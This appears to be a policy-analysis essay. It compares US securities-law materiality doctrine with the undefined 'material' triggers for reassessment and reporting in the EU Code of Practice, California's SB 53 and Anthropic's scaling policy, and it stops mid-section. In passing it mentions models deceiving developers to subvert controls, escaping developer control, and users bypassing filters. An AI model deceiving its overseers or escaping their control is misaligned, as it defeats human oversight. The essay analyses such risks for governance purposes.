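# Securities-Law Materiality as a Guide to "Material New Information" in AI Risk Policies

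## Where do AI risk policies use the word "material", and what do they leave undefined?

Information is material when it is important enough, to a specified reader or for a specified decision, that a legal duty attaches to it. The idea is most familiar from United States securities law, which forbids companies to mislead investors about material facts, and judges there have spent about fifty years working out which facts those are. The word now also appears in rules on the risk that advanced AI systems cause death or damage on a very large scale. Several of these rules require a developer to redo a risk assessment, publish a document or report an event once something "material" has changed, but they mostly leave the word undefined. Whether the securities-law meaning can fill the gap determines how long a developer may keep relying on an old risk assessment.

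Four concepts recur in these rules. A frontier AI framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its most capable models. It sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer looks for, what level of them counts as alarming, and what protections the developer will then add. In a risk report, the developer applies the framework to actual models and argues that their risks are acceptable. The core of the report is a safety argument, the chain of claims and evidence for that conclusion. For instance, a developer might argue that its model cannot give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, because the model failed tests that biologists designed to measure this and because filters block most such requests. Further training, better tools or a newly discovered way around the filters can invalidate part of this argument. A reassessment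 trigger is a clause that states which new facts oblige the developer to check the argument again.

"Material new information" is shorthand for the kind of information such clauses are meant to cover, not a quotation from the European, Californian or company texts discussed below. The wording of those texts varies, and the word "material" has at least four different functions in them.

### Reassessment under the EU Code

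*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted for the European Union, contains the most detailed triggers. Companies that sign the Code use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, although signing is not conclusive evidence that they do. Its safety chapter covers "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society from the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories send the European AI Office their frameworks and their risk reports, which the Code calls Model Reports.

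Under Measure 7.6 a signatory must update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". The drafters give five examples of such grounds:

- A condition has come about that the developer itself had listed, in the Model Report, as one under which its justification would no longer hold.
- The model's capabilities, propensities (its behavioural tendencies) or affordances (such as its access to tools) have changed or will change materially, for example through further training or more computing power at the time of use.
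- The model's use, or its integration into other systems, has changed or will change materially.
- Serious incidents or near misses have occurred that involve the model or a similar one.
- Developments have materially undermined the validity of the tests outside the laboratory, materially improved the state of the art in testing, or otherwise suggest that the risk assessment is "materially inaccurate".

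Three of the five grounds explain "materially" only by repeating the word. Another ties materiality to the safety argument by requiring developers to list the conditions under which their justification would fail. A fact is then material if it removes something the argument depends on. The ground about incidents has no test of importance, so a near miss at a rival company with a similar model would seem to count.

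The word matters because, when the trigger is met, the signatory must run the full process of identifying its systemic risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and adding protections if they are not. It may keep the parts of earlier assessments that still hold. It has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, but if the cause is a deliberate change to the model, it must finish before putting the changed version on the market.

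Measure 1.3 applies a similar trigger to the framework as a whole. A signatory must reassess its framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined", and otherwise every twelve months from the date it places the model on the market. The drafters give examples here too. First, the way the company develops models may be about to change materially, in a way that will foreseeably make at least one model's risks unacceptable. Second, serious incidents or near misses may have occurred, but in this Measure they count only if they are likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable. Third, at least one model's risks may have changed materially, or be likely to, because protections have become less effective or the model's capabilities or propensities have shifted.

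Separately from the materiality trigger, signatories must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. These updates could reveal anything a developer wrongly dismissed as immaterial, but signatories can sometimes skip them. A signatory can do so if it will release a more capable model within a month, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, or if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. Under this last exception, the six-month rule may not apply when outside researchers discover that a standard test badly underestimates what models can do, because the model itself is the same as before. The developer would then have to revisit its assessment only if the discovery "materially undermined" it.

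The word can also exempt developers from duties. In deciding whether a model is "similarly safe or safer", a signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that bring "no material increase in the systemic risk". If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer need not complete the six-month update or bring in outside evaluators for it. The drafters ask signatories to allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty in this comparison, which is more guidance than they give for "materially undermined".

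In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues do not define "material", although their entry for "similar model" relies on "materially similar" capabilities. They do define "appropriate", "near miss" and even "including", and they define "non-state external threats" as attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to one million euros on an operation. The closest guidance is a recital under which signatories read every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. For doubts about the Code's appendix on types of risk, the same recital refers signatories to the probability and severity of harm. The drafters did not extend that idea to "material", though it would be natural to do so.

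### Publication under the state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, uses "material" to describe changes to a developer's frontier AI framework. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes "a material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes the same duty and deadline.

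"Material" here describes a change to the framework document, so the 30-day period never begins if a company learns something alarming about its model but leaves its framework alone. The California Legislature set no standard for when new facts should lead to a new framework. It requires each large developer to describe how it approaches revisiting and updating its framework, "including any criteria that trigger updates". Each large developer therefore writes its own trigger for reassessment, and the word "any" leaves room to argue that a developer without such criteria has nothing to describe. A developer must also publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, and a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough. The definitions don't indicate whether "substantially" sets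 a higher threshold than "material", a lower one, or the same one.

It can be hard to tell whether an edit to a policy is material. In April 2026, Anthropic revised its own policy to clarify when AI would count as having dramatically sped up AI research. According to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the old text could have meant doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and the new text made clear that it meant the rate of progress. Anthropic did not regard this as a significant change of substance. But doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress, so someone who had understood the old text in terms of productivity would have seen the threshold rise considerably, and whether the edit was material depends on whose reading of the old text is used.

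### Statements, and the definition of the risk

California's legislators also used the word to limit liability for what developers say. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Developers have a defence if they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances at the time. The word "materially" excludes trivial errors here. A wrong decimal in a table of test scores would presumably not breach the clause, but falsely claiming to have tested a safeguard presumably would. This clause is closer to securities law than any other use of the word in these texts, but it does not require developers to reassess anything. They can comply by saying nothing, unless another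 duty requires them to speak.

The Californian law defines "catastrophic risk" as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. "Materially contribute" refers to how large a part the model played in causing the harm. "Material risk" is harder to interpret. The definition already sets the size of the harm in numbers, so "material" most plausibly refers to likelihood, for which the law gives no number. It therefore leaves unclear whether a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths is a material risk, or whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is.

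This gap affects many of the law's other duties because they use the defined term "catastrophic risk". The law defines a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a developer that considers a danger too remote to be "material" can conclude that its framework need not address it. The same problem affects incident reporting. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". With the definition written out, this means a material increase in a material risk of a material contribution to disaster. The developer must judge materiality at each of these three points, and could decide at any of them that it has nothing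 to report.

### Other words for the same judgment

Companies that write their own rules can choose other words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, is a voluntary framework, and the company deals with statutory definitions such as California's in separate compliance documents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that the separate "frontier compliance framework" is weaker and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

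Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it commits to analysing the risks of any model that it releases publicly and determines to be "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also commits to analysing the risks of a model in internal use within 30 days of determining that the model could pose risks, from misalignment or from automated research, that "significantly exceed" those of all the models it has already analysed publicly.

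Both situations depend on comparing models, which makes them easier to apply than "materially undermined", but they cover fewer cases. If someone found a reliable way around the filters on a model already on the market, Anthropic could, on the wording alone, wait for its next regular report, because no more capable model would have appeared. The policy also uses the phrase "noteworthy new information", but not as a trigger. When Anthropic reviews past decisions to use models internally that no risk report covered at the time, it commits to discussing whether those decisions still look reasonable in light of such information. The word "material" appears in the rules on breaches of the policy, which say that if a staff report of noncompliance proves correct and involves "a material safety risk", Anthropic must promptly notify its board and may tell the public. The policy does not define "significantly",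 "noteworthy" or "material". In one place, a rule on redacted reports, Anthropic names a reader whose judgment counts, a "reasonable external safety researcher".

### The November 2026 determination

Events in November 2026 show how far two careful people could differ over such a clause. One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company treats it as met if it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would see without significant AI contributions, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. On 5 November the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) published a study based on internal data and staff interviews. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a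 year earlier. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

Anthropic then took a position in two documents. In the system card (a technical and safety description) for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). On 10 November, it amended the prospectus for its planned share offering and told investors that it had determined the threshold to be met. It based this determination on its rate of progress and its expectations for future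 models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Suppose that Measure 7.6 of the EU Code governs the Model Report for a model that Anthropic had released some months earlier. Readers could disagree about whether the justification for accepting that model's risks has been "materially undermined". One could say it has not, because the model can do exactly what it could do in October, the determination is about models that do not yet exist, and at the lower end of METR's interval progress has not doubled. Another could say it has, because the justification presumably assumed that the company would have time to notice trouble and strengthen its protections, and both METR and the company now have reason to think there will be less time.

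The reader who wants to wait for the next model can point out that Measure 7.6 covers a justification that "has been" undermined, whereas Measure 1.3 adds "or will be". The other reader can cite a recital under which signatories take the trajectory of research and development into account when they identify systemic risks. The two readers agree on what METR found and on what Anthropic told its investors, but disagree about whether the company has to reopen its assessment.

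## What does the reasonable-investor test ask, and why have courts refused to replace it with a number?

Under the reasonable-investor test, American courts ask whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important in making a decision. The fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that the answer is yes. The Supreme Court set this standard in 1976, in a case about shareholder voting. Companies have since asked for rules that are easier to apply. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission rejected a percentage threshold, and the Supreme Court refused to require that a negotiation reach a particular stage before it could be material.

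### "Would" instead of "might"

The 1976 case began in February 1969, when National Industries bought 34 percent of the voting stock of TSC Industries. Five of National's nominees then joined TSC's ten-member board, according to LexPlug's *TSC Indus., Inc. v. Northway, Inc*, and National's president, Stanley Yarmuth, became its chairman. Later that year the board approved a merger with National, though National's members abstained, according to Quimbee's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc*. The two companies then sent TSC's shareholders a joint proxy statement, the document that explains a proposal before a vote.

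Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued both companies, claiming that the proxy statement was incomplete and materially misleading, according to the appeals court ruling published on Justia. Among other things, Northway complained that the statement did not say that Yarmuth was chairman of TSC, a fact relevant to whether National already controlled the company it was buying.

The appeals court agreed with Northway and counted as material every fact that a reasonable shareholder might consider important. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and changed "might" to "would", because almost any fact might matter to somebody. A missing fact was material if it would have carried real weight in a reasonable shareholder's thinking, even without proof that it would have changed anyone's vote. Twelve years later, in *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988), the Court recalled why the standard should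 not be too low. Managers afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information", and the shareholders would make worse decisions.

The justices also put the test in a second form, which has become at least as influential. An omitted fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. Under this test, the importance of Yarmuth's chairmanship depended on what shareholders already knew. The proxy statement had told them that National owned 34 percent of TSC, that half of TSC's directors were National's nominees, and that Yarmuth was National's president. These facts gave shareholders good reason to suspect that National controlled TSC, and the justices did not think the chairmanship so obviously important that a judge could declare it material without a trial.

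### The elements of the test

In *Basic*, the Court extended the test from shareholder votes to fraud in the buying and selling of shares. Rule 10b-5, the main federal prohibition on such fraud, covers false statements of a material fact and omissions of a material fact that make other statements misleading. All six justices who took part adopted the 1976 standard for this rule, and neither side had argued for another. Jurors today hear much the same standard. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, publishes a model instruction, *18.3 Securities—Misrepresentations or Omissions—Materiality*, last revised in December 2025.

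Both versions depend on a hypothetical reader, so neither the plaintiff's opinion of the fact nor the managers' settles whether it is material. The standard is the same whoever brings the case, and it does not become stricter because insiders profited from the secret, although the U.S. Supreme Court accepts their trading as a sign that the fact was important. Judges also assume that the reader is fairly diligent. According to the Ninth Circuit, a reasonable investor has money at stake, looks for relevant information, and pays attention to hedges, disclaimers and apparent contradictions in the text around a statement.

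The reasonable investor is deciding how to vote, in the 1976 case, or whether to buy or sell, under Rule 10b-5. A fact can be important for one decision and useless for another. In *Sneed v. Talphera* (2025), Ninth Circuit judges considered a warning letter from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about what a drug company had to tell healthcare providers. They reasoned that a duty to give providers certain instructions does not make those instructions relevant to investors.

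"Substantial likelihood" refers to how confident a judge or juror must be that a reasonable investor would care about the fact, not to how likely the reported event is. An investor would almost certainly want to know about merger talks, even ones that will probably fail. For such uncertain events, the Court weighs how likely the event is against how large its effect would be.

Courts judge a fact against the total mix of information already available, so a dramatic fact that everyone knows changes nothing. A minor fact may still be material if it adds something important to what investors already know. This comparison can be difficult when the subject is technical. The Ninth Circuit expects investors who sue over highly technical information to explain why one set of data would have meant something different to them than another.

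Finally, jurors must judge materiality by the circumstances at the time of the statement or omission, regardless of whether the danger later came about. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock-market regulator, argued in *Basic* that a possible merger may matter to investors even if no merger follows, and the justices agreed. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that ignored a credible report that its filters could be bypassed could not defend itself by pointing out that nobody had yet been hurt as a result.

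Measure 7.6 of the EU Code contains some of these elements. It requires developers to update a risk report when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification "has been materially undermined". The existing justification is the baseline, the decision is whether to keep accepting the model's risks, and "reasonable grounds" sets the level of confidence. But the drafters did not name a reader. If they had, the two people who disagreed in November 2026 about the evidence on Anthropic's research speed would both have been asking whether that reader would consider the evidence important in deciding whether to accept the risks, though they might still have reached different answers.

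### Puffery

Judges treat a company's vaguest praise of itself, which they call puffery, as immaterial. A reasonable investor expects managers to be enthusiastic about their own business and cannot verify a phrase like "we are excited about our prospects", so the phrase does not change the total mix of information.

The category can include statements about important subjects. In a 2024 case that the Ninth Circuit cites, its judges classed statements by the biopharmaceutical company Sorrento Therapeutics about a promising cure for COVID-19 as enthusiasm and corporate optimism. An actual cure would presumably have transformed the company, but the statements were immaterial because they were expressions of optimism.

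An AI developer that calls its safety culture "world-class" has said almost nothing that could be false. If it says that outside experts tested its model for three weeks before release, someone can check that claim. A rule that punishes only materially misleading statements therefore gives a cautious developer some reason to prefer the vague statement, though the specific one is far more useful for judging the risk.

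### Merger talks before an agreement

*Basic* was also where the Court first explained at length why it would not accept a bright-line rule, meaning a fixed criterion that replaces case-by-case judgment. From September 1976, directors and officers of Basic Incorporated held meetings and telephone calls with Combustion Engineering about a possible merger. During 1977 and 1978, Basic made three public statements denying that it was negotiating or that it knew of any development that would explain the heavy trading in its shares. On 19 December 1978, its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued because they believed the denials had kept the price down.

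The company argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides reach an "agreement in principle" on price and structure. Some appeals courts had accepted this rule. It would have been easy to apply, but it would have let companies hide their talks or lie about them before that stage without violating Rule 10b-5.

Supporters of the rule offered three justifications, and Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, rejected all of them. The first was that most early talks collapse, so news of them would give investors false hope. Blackmun answered with a lower-court judge's line that this "assumes that investors are nitwits" who cannot understand that mergers are risky until they close. The second was that secrecy helps companies complete good deals. He replied that secrecy might affect whether a company has a duty to speak, but not whether the talks matter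 to someone about to sell shares. The third was that managers need a clear rule. Blackmun conceded that a bright line is easier to follow, but he thought any rule that makes a single fact decisive in every case must cover either too much or too little.

The last reply is the most general, but Blackmun's more telling point against this particular rule was that none of its supporters had explained why investors would start to care when the parties agreed on price. Nothing about the investor's decision justified drawing the line there. Blackmun also cited an advisory committee that had told the SEC in 1977 that certainty about materiality was an "illusory" goal, because the concept is a matter of judgment and nobody could translate it into a numerical formula.

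The Court rejected an opposite rule in the same opinion. The appeals court had held that once a company denies that merger talks exist, even insignificant talks become material because they make the denial untrue. Blackmun answered that a false statement does not create liability if the fact it misrepresents is unimportant. The Los Angeles Times (1988) wrote that the Court appeared to be seeking a midpoint between requiring companies to fully disclose merger talks and letting them deny everything.

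Lower courts had already been judging whether negotiations were material without requiring them to reach a fixed stage. Blackmun cited one case in which judges found negotiations material four months before any agreement in principle, and another in which they found an offer to negotiate immaterial because the target never acknowledged it and it was withdrawn within two days. One could have guessed both results without a formula. For the harder cases between them, the opinion lists evidence to look for, such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and direct negotiations, but makes no single item necessary or sufficient.

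### The five percent rule of thumb

Many companies and auditors used a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5 percent in a financial statement was immaterial unless it involved something egregious, such as theft by senior managers. Some companies exploited this rule. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes a speech in which SEC chairman Arthur Levitt complained of companies that "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling" and then argue that the effect on profit is too small to matter.

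The agency's staff responded in August 1999 with the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). It is guidance on how the staff apply the law, not a binding rule. The staff imagine a company that has overstated its net income by 4 percent and, because no item is wrong by more than 5 percent, decides with its auditor to leave the error in place. They say that it may not do so on that ground alone. The percentage is acceptable as a first step, to support a preliminary assumption that an error is unlikely to matter. After that, the company and its auditor have to consider the circumstances, and the staff list nine that could make a small error material:

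- The error is in something the company can measure precisely, or in an estimate, in which case the imprecision of the estimate matters.
- It hides a change in earnings or another trend.
- It hides a failure to meet the forecasts that financial analysts have agreed on.
- It turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse.
- It affects a part of the business that the company has described as important to its operations or profits.
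- It affects whether the company complies with regulations.
- It affects whether the company complies with the terms of its loans or other contracts.
- It increases managers' pay, for example by helping them to qualify for a bonus.
- It helps to conceal an unlawful transaction.

Several of these circumstances involve crossing a line that someone already treats as important. A 1 percent error matters if it moves a company from a small loss to a small profit, or from breaching its loan terms to complying with them. A small rise in an AI model's test score could likewise matter if it took the model past a threshold in the developer's framework.

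The item about precision is harder to apply to AI risk. The staff quote an accounting standard under which a deviation that would be material in a company's unpaid bills might be trivial in its estimate of what a lawsuit will cost, because nobody can estimate lawsuits accurately. That makes sense in accounting, where demanding precision would be pointless. But for a catastrophic risk, the difficulty of measuring it seems at least as good a reason to look again as to ignore a change in the estimate.

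The SEC staff also warn against judging errors only one at a time. A company cannot excuse overstated revenue by pointing to expenses overstated by the same amount, even though the profit figure is correct, and errors too small to matter in any one year can become material as they accumulate. Similarly, a developer that compared each new model only with the previous one could judge every increase in risk immaterial even as the total increase became material.

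The staff also address the trick that Levitt described. Managers' intent can be strong evidence that an error is material, since managers who adjust a figure on purpose presumably expect investors to notice the difference, but intent does not itself make the error material. The staff add that investors would generally want to know if a company made a practice of misstating its earnings by just under a threshold. Even an immaterial error may be unlawful if it is deliberate, because companies have a separate statutory duty to keep records that are accurate "in reasonable detail", regardless of materiality.

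Share-price movements, unlike a 5 percent threshold, reflect what actual investors do when they learn a fact, but the SEC's staff give them only a limited role in judging materiality. The staff say managers who expect an error to cause a significant market reaction should take that into account. They also quote the accounting standard-setters' view that market reaction alone is "too blunt an instrument to be depended on". The Ninth Circuit is more sceptical. It has declined to require an immediate change in the share price as proof of materiality, and it treats price movements as evidence of whether investors relied on a statement, which is a separate part of a fraud claim.

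When the bulletin turned 25, a committee that advises the SEC on investors' interests discussed whether it needed changing. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that the experts who spoke thought the bulletin had held up well. One of them, former SEC chief accountant Lynn Turner, had designed it, so he was likely to approve of it.

### Reports of lost smell

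Statistical significance was a more respectable candidate for a bright line, because scientists rely on it. A result is statistically significant when it would be unlikely to arise by chance alone. Matrixx Initiatives sold a cold remedy called Zicam, which brought in 70 percent of its sales, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Determines Materiality Standard Adverse Event Reports*. The company received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell (anosmia) but did not disclose the reports, and investors sued for securities fraud.

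Matrixx replied that the reports could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. According to the question presented in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2010), three appeals courts had held that drug companies need not disclose such reports until the numbers were statistically significant, but the Ninth Circuit had expressly disagreed.

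In March 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the investors. OINDPnews' *US Supreme Court rules against Matrixx in Zicam case* (2011) quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor's central point that statistical significance is not the only reliable indication of causation, and that doctors and the FDA also act on other evidence. When an injury is rare, a handful of cases may fall short of significance even if the drug caused every one of them, and with voluntary reports nobody knows how many users suffered the injury without reporting it. A regulator may issue a warning anyway, and customers may stop buying. In 2009 the FDA warned consumers not to use the product, five years after a television news programme raised the concern. A reasonable investor would want to know about such a risk well before scientists had established whether the drug caused the injury.

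Sotomayor held that the existence of reports alone does not satisfy the test, since people who take a popular medicine fall ill for many reasons. She wrote that "something more is needed", and that it can come from "the source, content, and context of the reports", as quoted in Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws*.

In this case there was much more. The reports came from medical experts and researchers, and, as National Law Review's *United States Supreme Court Reiterates Materiality Standard* explains, they plausibly indicated a reliable causal link between Zicam and the loss of smell. Consumers would also probably have thought the risk much greater than the benefit, because Zicam was a product for the common cold. The same risk might be tolerable in a cancer drug. Zicam brought in most of the company's revenue, so anything that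 drove customers away threatened the whole business.

Matrixx's statements made its position worse, although they bear mainly on whether it misled investors and whether it did so knowingly. After learning of a researcher's presentation linking Zicam to anosmia, Matrixx forecast that its earnings would rise by 50 percent, and later by 80 percent (HBW Insight, 2011). It called any suggestion of a link "completely unfounded and misleading". It also issued a press release implying that studies had cleared the product, but Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* points out that the company had not conducted any studies of the question.

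The justices decided only that the investors' allegations were strong enough for the case to proceed, not that Zicam had harmed anyone. Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* argues for a narrow reading of their remarks on causation, because reports like these are weak evidence that a product caused an injury. That seems right and is compatible with the ruling, since a report can deserve an investor's attention without proving causation. Statistical significance, where it can be calculated, is still relevant to how much attention the report deserves.

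Developers of AI models also receive scattered reports, such as users' claims to have bypassed a model's filters, and many of these will be mistaken or trivial. Under Measure 7.6 of the EU Code, near misses can count as grounds for an update without any test of importance. A plausible test would consider a report's source, content and context. A working method from an experienced biosecurity researcher would pass, while an anonymous boast with no details would not.

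### Is the standard too unpredictable?

Companies object that they cannot know in advance what a court will consider important. The legal scholar Amanda Rose, in *The "Reasonable Investor" of Federal Securities Law*, takes this complaint seriously and compares the reasonable investor with the "reasonable person" of negligence law, the imaginary careful person whose conduct jurors compare with the defendant's. Jurors have a fair idea of how a careful person behaves in ordinary life, but most do not know how a careful investor reads a set of accounts. The law also does not specify whether the reasonable investor is an ordinary saver or a market professional.

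The amounts at stake make the uncertainty worse. Settlements of securities class actions averaged more than $5 billion a year in the decade before Rose's article appeared in 2017. Investors had filed nearly 5,000 such suits since the end of 1995, but only 21 had gone to trial. Most of the rest were dismissed or settled, so companies have few verdicts from which to learn what the standard requires.

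Rose also argues that uncertainty changes what companies tell investors. Some withhold useful information because they fear a court will find it misleading. Others add trivial details because they fear liability for omitting something. A vague standard can therefore cause the same avalanche of trivial details that the justices in 1976 feared from a low standard.

She nevertheless rejects bright lines, because they would create loopholes that companies could use to defraud investors, and because nobody can measure whether the added certainty would be worth it. She proposes two reforms instead. The SEC or Congress would define the reasonable investor but keep the weighing of facts as flexible as it is now, and Congress would let judges apply the test before trial with expert evidence. The cases give considerable support to her objection to bright lines. A 5 percent rule would have excused errors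 that turned losses into profits, and an agreement-in-principle rule would have let Basic deny its talks until shortly before the sale. Levitt's complaint shows that the worry about evasion is also real.

However, most of these rejected rules let a company treat a fact as immaterial if it fell below 5 percent, came before an agreement in principle or lacked statistical significance, so companies gained by staying just under the threshold. The argument about evasion has much less force against a rule that certain facts are always material and everything else is left to judgment. Such a rule would still catch some unimportant facts, and for that reason the Court in *Basic* rejected the idea that a denial makes any talks material. But the rejected rule there could have made a company liable for fraud over something insignificant. If an AI policy listed findings that always require a reassessment,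 an unimportant finding would lead only to an unnecessary reassessment.

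## How does the test weigh a small chance of a very large event?

American courts decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing both its probability and its magnitude, so an unlikely event can be material if its effect would be large enough. This makes the test attractive for AI risk, where much of the worry is about disasters that will probably never happen. But judges developed it with mines and mergers in mind, and it is much less helpful for a one-in-a-million chance of thousands of deaths.

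### The drill core at Timmins

The balance comes from *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (1968), heard by nine judges of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Texas Gulf Sulphur was a mining company that had been exploring eastern Canada since 1957. Its aerial surveys had found several thousand places where the rock conducted electricity unusually well or badly. On 8 November 1963 it began drilling at one of them, near Timmins, Ontario. Four days later the hole was 655 feet deep, and the company's chief geologist estimated by eye that about 600 feet of the core averaged 1.15 percent copper and 8.64 percent zinc. A chemical analysis in December gave similar figures and also found silver. The company's geophysicist and four of its expert witnesses had never seen or heard of a comparable first hole in a deposit of this kind.

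Texas Gulf did not control the surrounding land, so it kept the result secret. It concealed the hole, deliberately drilled a barren one away from the anomaly, and stopped exploring there until the end of March 1964, when it had bought the land it wanted. Meanwhile, several people who knew about the core, and others they had allegedly tipped off, bought shares in the company. They also bought calls, which are options to buy shares at a fixed price and are worth exercising only if the price rises. The group owned 1,135 shares and no calls before the discovery, and 8,235 shares and 12,300 calls by the time drilling resumed. One buyer, a company lawyer, bought his first call on any stock on the day he helped prepare an offer for land near the hole.

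By 11 April, New York newspapers were reporting a major ore strike. In a press release the next day, the company called the reports exaggerated and said that recent drilling had led to "preliminary indications that more drilling would be required". On 16 April it announced a strike of at least 25 million tons. Its shares, which had closed at about $17 on the day drilling began, closed at about $36 on the day of the announcement and were selling for more than $58 a month later.

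The SEC sued the company and the insiders who had traded. The trial judge decided that the drilling results had become material only on the evening of 9 April, after the company had drilled several more holes. He thought the first core was too "remote" to count because all the experts agreed that a single core does not establish an ore body, much less a mine.

Most of the appeals judges disagreed. Writing for them, Judge Waterman said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing its "indicated probability" against its "anticipated magnitude", "in light of the totality of the company activity". He described the probability of a mine only as "more than marginal", but the mine would be vast, the core was remarkably rich, and the ore lay close enough to the surface for cheap open-pit mining. The first core was therefore material in November, almost five months before the trial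 judge's date. Waterman added that speculators count as reasonable investors too, citing a textbook by the defendants' expert witness that describes how an intelligent speculator weighs risks against possible gains.

Waterman also relied heavily on the insiders' purchases, which he called the only truly objective evidence of the core's importance. The people who knew most about the core had bought short-term calls, some for the first time. He saw no reason why outside investors with the same knowledge would have been less interested.

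The majority sent the question of whether the press release was misleading back to the trial judge. They thought the company should have published the basic drilling results, without claiming success, so that investors could assess the prospect themselves.

### Judge Moore's objections

Judge Moore's dissent, which the chief judge joined, made two criticisms of this reasoning that matter for AI. One was that nobody could estimate the probability. Experts for both sides had declined to say what lay beyond a core little more than an inch wide, and one recalled drilling 52 holes around a very attractive first one and finding no more ore. Texas Gulf had already drilled 65 equally promising anomalies without finding a commercial mine. Moore thought his colleagues had made themselves mining experts.

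The record of the 65 anomalies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were equally promising only before anyone drilled them. They show how likely a mine was at Timmins before the core came up. The core was the new information, and nobody suggested that the other 65 had produced one like it. Moore's broader point is harder to answer. Waterman could rely on "more than marginal" only because a mine would be so valuable that almost any appreciable chance of one would have interested an investor. If the case had depended on whether the chance was 1 percent or 0.01 percent, he would have had no way to decide it.

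Moore's other criticism was that the purchases revealed only the buyers' motives. He accepted that the core had influenced them, but argued that people gamble on all sorts of hopes. They do, though the test is what a reasonable investor would consider important, and it is hard to think of better evidence of that than what well-informed people did with their own money.

An AI company's conduct could be evidence of materiality in a similar way. Suppose a developer sees a worrying test result, restricts its employees' access to the model the same day, and later maintains that the result was immaterial to its risk report. The restriction suggests that the result was material. But this kind of evidence needs more care than the trading did, because regulators want to encourage precautions, and companies would have a reason to take fewer if every precaution counted as an admission.

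### Mergers, and the balance as arithmetic

In *Basic* (1988), the US Supreme Court adopted the balance from *Texas Gulf* for merger talks. The company had three times denied it was negotiating, and the trial judge had dismissed the shareholders' claim because the talks were not "destined, with reasonable certainty" to produce an agreement in principle. Justice Blackmun rejected that requirement. He also endorsed a remark by Judge Friendly in a later Second Circuit case, that being bought out is "the most important event that can occur in a small corporation's life", namely its death. A larger event can be material at a lower probability, so news of such a merger can become material earlier than news of a smaller transaction, even though most talks at that stage probably fail.

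Blackmun told lower courts how to assess probability and magnitude. He listed board resolutions and instructions to bankers as signs of probability, because they show interest at the top of the companies. Signs of magnitude include the size of the two companies and how far the offer might exceed the market price. In *Basic*, the probability changed while the magnitude probably stayed much the same. In October 1976, a strategic plan at Combustion Engineering, the eventual buyer, listed the objective "Acquire Basic Inc. $30 million", which on its own shows only that one side was interested. Basic issued its denials in October 1977, September 1978 and November 1978, and its board accepted an offer that December. The same talks could therefore have been immaterial at the first denial and material at the last, but Blackmun left that question to the lower courts.

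The simplest way to express the balance is as a multiplication:

expected effect = probability × magnitude

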